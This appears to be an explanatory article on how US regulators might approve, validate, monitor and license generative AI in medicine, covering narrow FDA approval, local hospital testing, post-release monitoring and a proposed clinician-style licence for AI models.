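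The FDA also approved a list of future changes in advance, such as new languages and new ways to enter data. Each changed version must pass all of its automated tests and leave the dosing logic unchanged. This is a good way to handle updates to the algorithm, but it is less clear how well it would handle an update to the language model. If the model recorded a spoken "one-eighteen" as 180, the algorithm could calculate the wrong dose even if it worked correctly.

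Narrow approval gives up most of what made general models attractive to Moor and colleagues. A hospital with 50 uses would need 50 approvals, and its doctors might turn to an unapproved chatbot for everything else. But 3,000 test cases are feasible for one task, and several narrow products can share one underlying model. The FDA has suggested that model developers could file confidential information about a model once and let many device makers cite it. Filing would be voluntary, and the agency acknowledges developers have little incentive to disclose much.

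### Warnings outside tested uses

Moor and colleagues preferred to keep the general model and have it warn users who go beyond its tested uses. To give that warning, the system must recognise untested requests, and models are poor at detecting their own limits. For example, when Tahermazandarani and colleagues removed the correct option from multiple-choice questions, GPT-5 usually chose a wrong one.

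A separate program could make that judgement instead of the model by comparing each request with a list of approved tasks, and its developer could measure how often it lets unapproved requests through. Long conversations would be the hardest to check, because a patient might begin by asking what a drug does and end by asking how much to take, with no single message that looks out of place. If the program warned doctors too often, they would learn to ignore it, so the approved list would have to cover most of what they ask.

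### Testing at each hospital

Alon Bergman, a health economist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Penn LDI, the university's health policy institute, that hospitals should treat local validation as "nonnegotiable". Bergman cited the Epic Sepsis Model, a prediction tool whose vendor reported good results that other hospitals could not count on. The X-ray models that Zech and colleagues tested had a similar problem.

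Few hospitals could thoroughly validate a general clinical model on each task they use it for. A small clinic might collect 300 cases of one task in a year. If the model made no harmful errors in those cases, the clinic could conclude with 95% confidence that the rate of harmful errors was below about 1 in 100, but the model might have changed by then.

A local test can show whether the model does much worse at one hospital than elsewhere. A sample of 100 cases would usually reveal a fall in accuracy from 90% to 80%. Rare harm is harder to measure, and the evidence would have to come from many hospitals together, using the same version of the model and the same definition of a harmful error. Shadow use suits this well because it tests the model on real patients without exposing them to its mistakes. A hospital that also wants to recalibrate the model's confidence could use some of its cases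 for that, but should keep the rest for testing.

### Monitoring after release

The most contentious question in the FDA's paper is whether to accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which sells regulatory and engineering services to device makers, strongly favours doing so. It argues that a study before release measures one version at one moment and can bankrupt a small company, while monitoring finds failures that nobody predicted.

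The drawback is that patients encounter the errors first. If a model makes harmful errors in 1 of every 1,000 cases, about ten of the first 10,000 patients will be exposed to one. Clinicians who reviewed one case in 50 would probably see none of the ten. A second AI model could monitor every case, and the FDA asks whether such "supervisory agents" would be acceptable. However, different models can miss the same things, as Wind and colleagues found when they had groups of three models vote.

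Supporters of shorter testing before release can fairly argue that no affordable study would find every rare error. That is a good reason to monitor every product after release, but a weaker reason to shorten the earlier tests, which catch the common errors. The best compromise is probably to release low-risk functions after modest testing, start with few patients, and expand only as the number of reviewed cases grows.

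Lenz says the FDA has suggested filling gaps in the evidence with data collected after release but has been reluctant to do so in practice. That may be changing. Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026) reports that the government is letting medical AI reach patients before it has been proven safe, which would go further than anything the discussion paper proposes.

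### A licence like a clinician's

Medicine relies on examinations, supervised practice and limits on what each clinician may do, rather than testing new doctors on every possible patient. Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* describes a 2025 proposal by Eric Bressman and colleagues that regulators license AI in a similar way, under a federal digital licensing board. Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel set out a version for autonomous systems in April 2026, and the FDA's paper cites it.

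Bergman explained to Penn LDI how licensing a clinical model would work in a rural clinic that has lost most of its doctors. The model would first have to match or beat the median human score on all three steps of the US licensing examination and any relevant specialist examinations. It would then treat a set number of patients while clinicians reviewed its cases. If it did well, it would receive a licence for that setting and a defined range of work, perhaps taking histories and recommending next steps but not prescribing alone. The licence would last one or two years, with monitoring throughout.

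Passing a medical examination is weaker evidence of competence for a model than for a doctor. A person who passes has usually also learned to examine patients, ask for missing facts and recognise when to call for help, but a model's score doesn't show that it can do these things. The leading models score about 96% on MedQA, and Wu and colleagues found no significant correlation between MedQA scores and the safety of a model's advice. An examination result may also not apply to the model in use, because a company can replace a model overnight.

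The supervised period partly addresses this objection because it tests the system on the work it will do. Its value depends on the number of patients. Three hundred cases without a harmful error would rule out only a harmful-error rate above 1 in 100, and the clinic in Bergman's example has hardly any clinicians left to review them. Regulators could let several similar clinics pool their cases and require a new supervised period after any major update.

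To run the system, Bergman's group wants Congress to create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight, funded by developers' fees, whose certificates would bind the states. In the meantime, states are making their own rules. Utah allows AI to prescribe some drugs, and California forbids insurers to use AI to deny coverage. A journal editorial on Bressman's proposal questions who would be responsible for a licensed system. A doctor who makes a serious mistake can lose the right to practise, but withdrawing a model's licence penalises only the company or hospital behind it. Legislators would therefore have to specify which of them is responsible for the harm.
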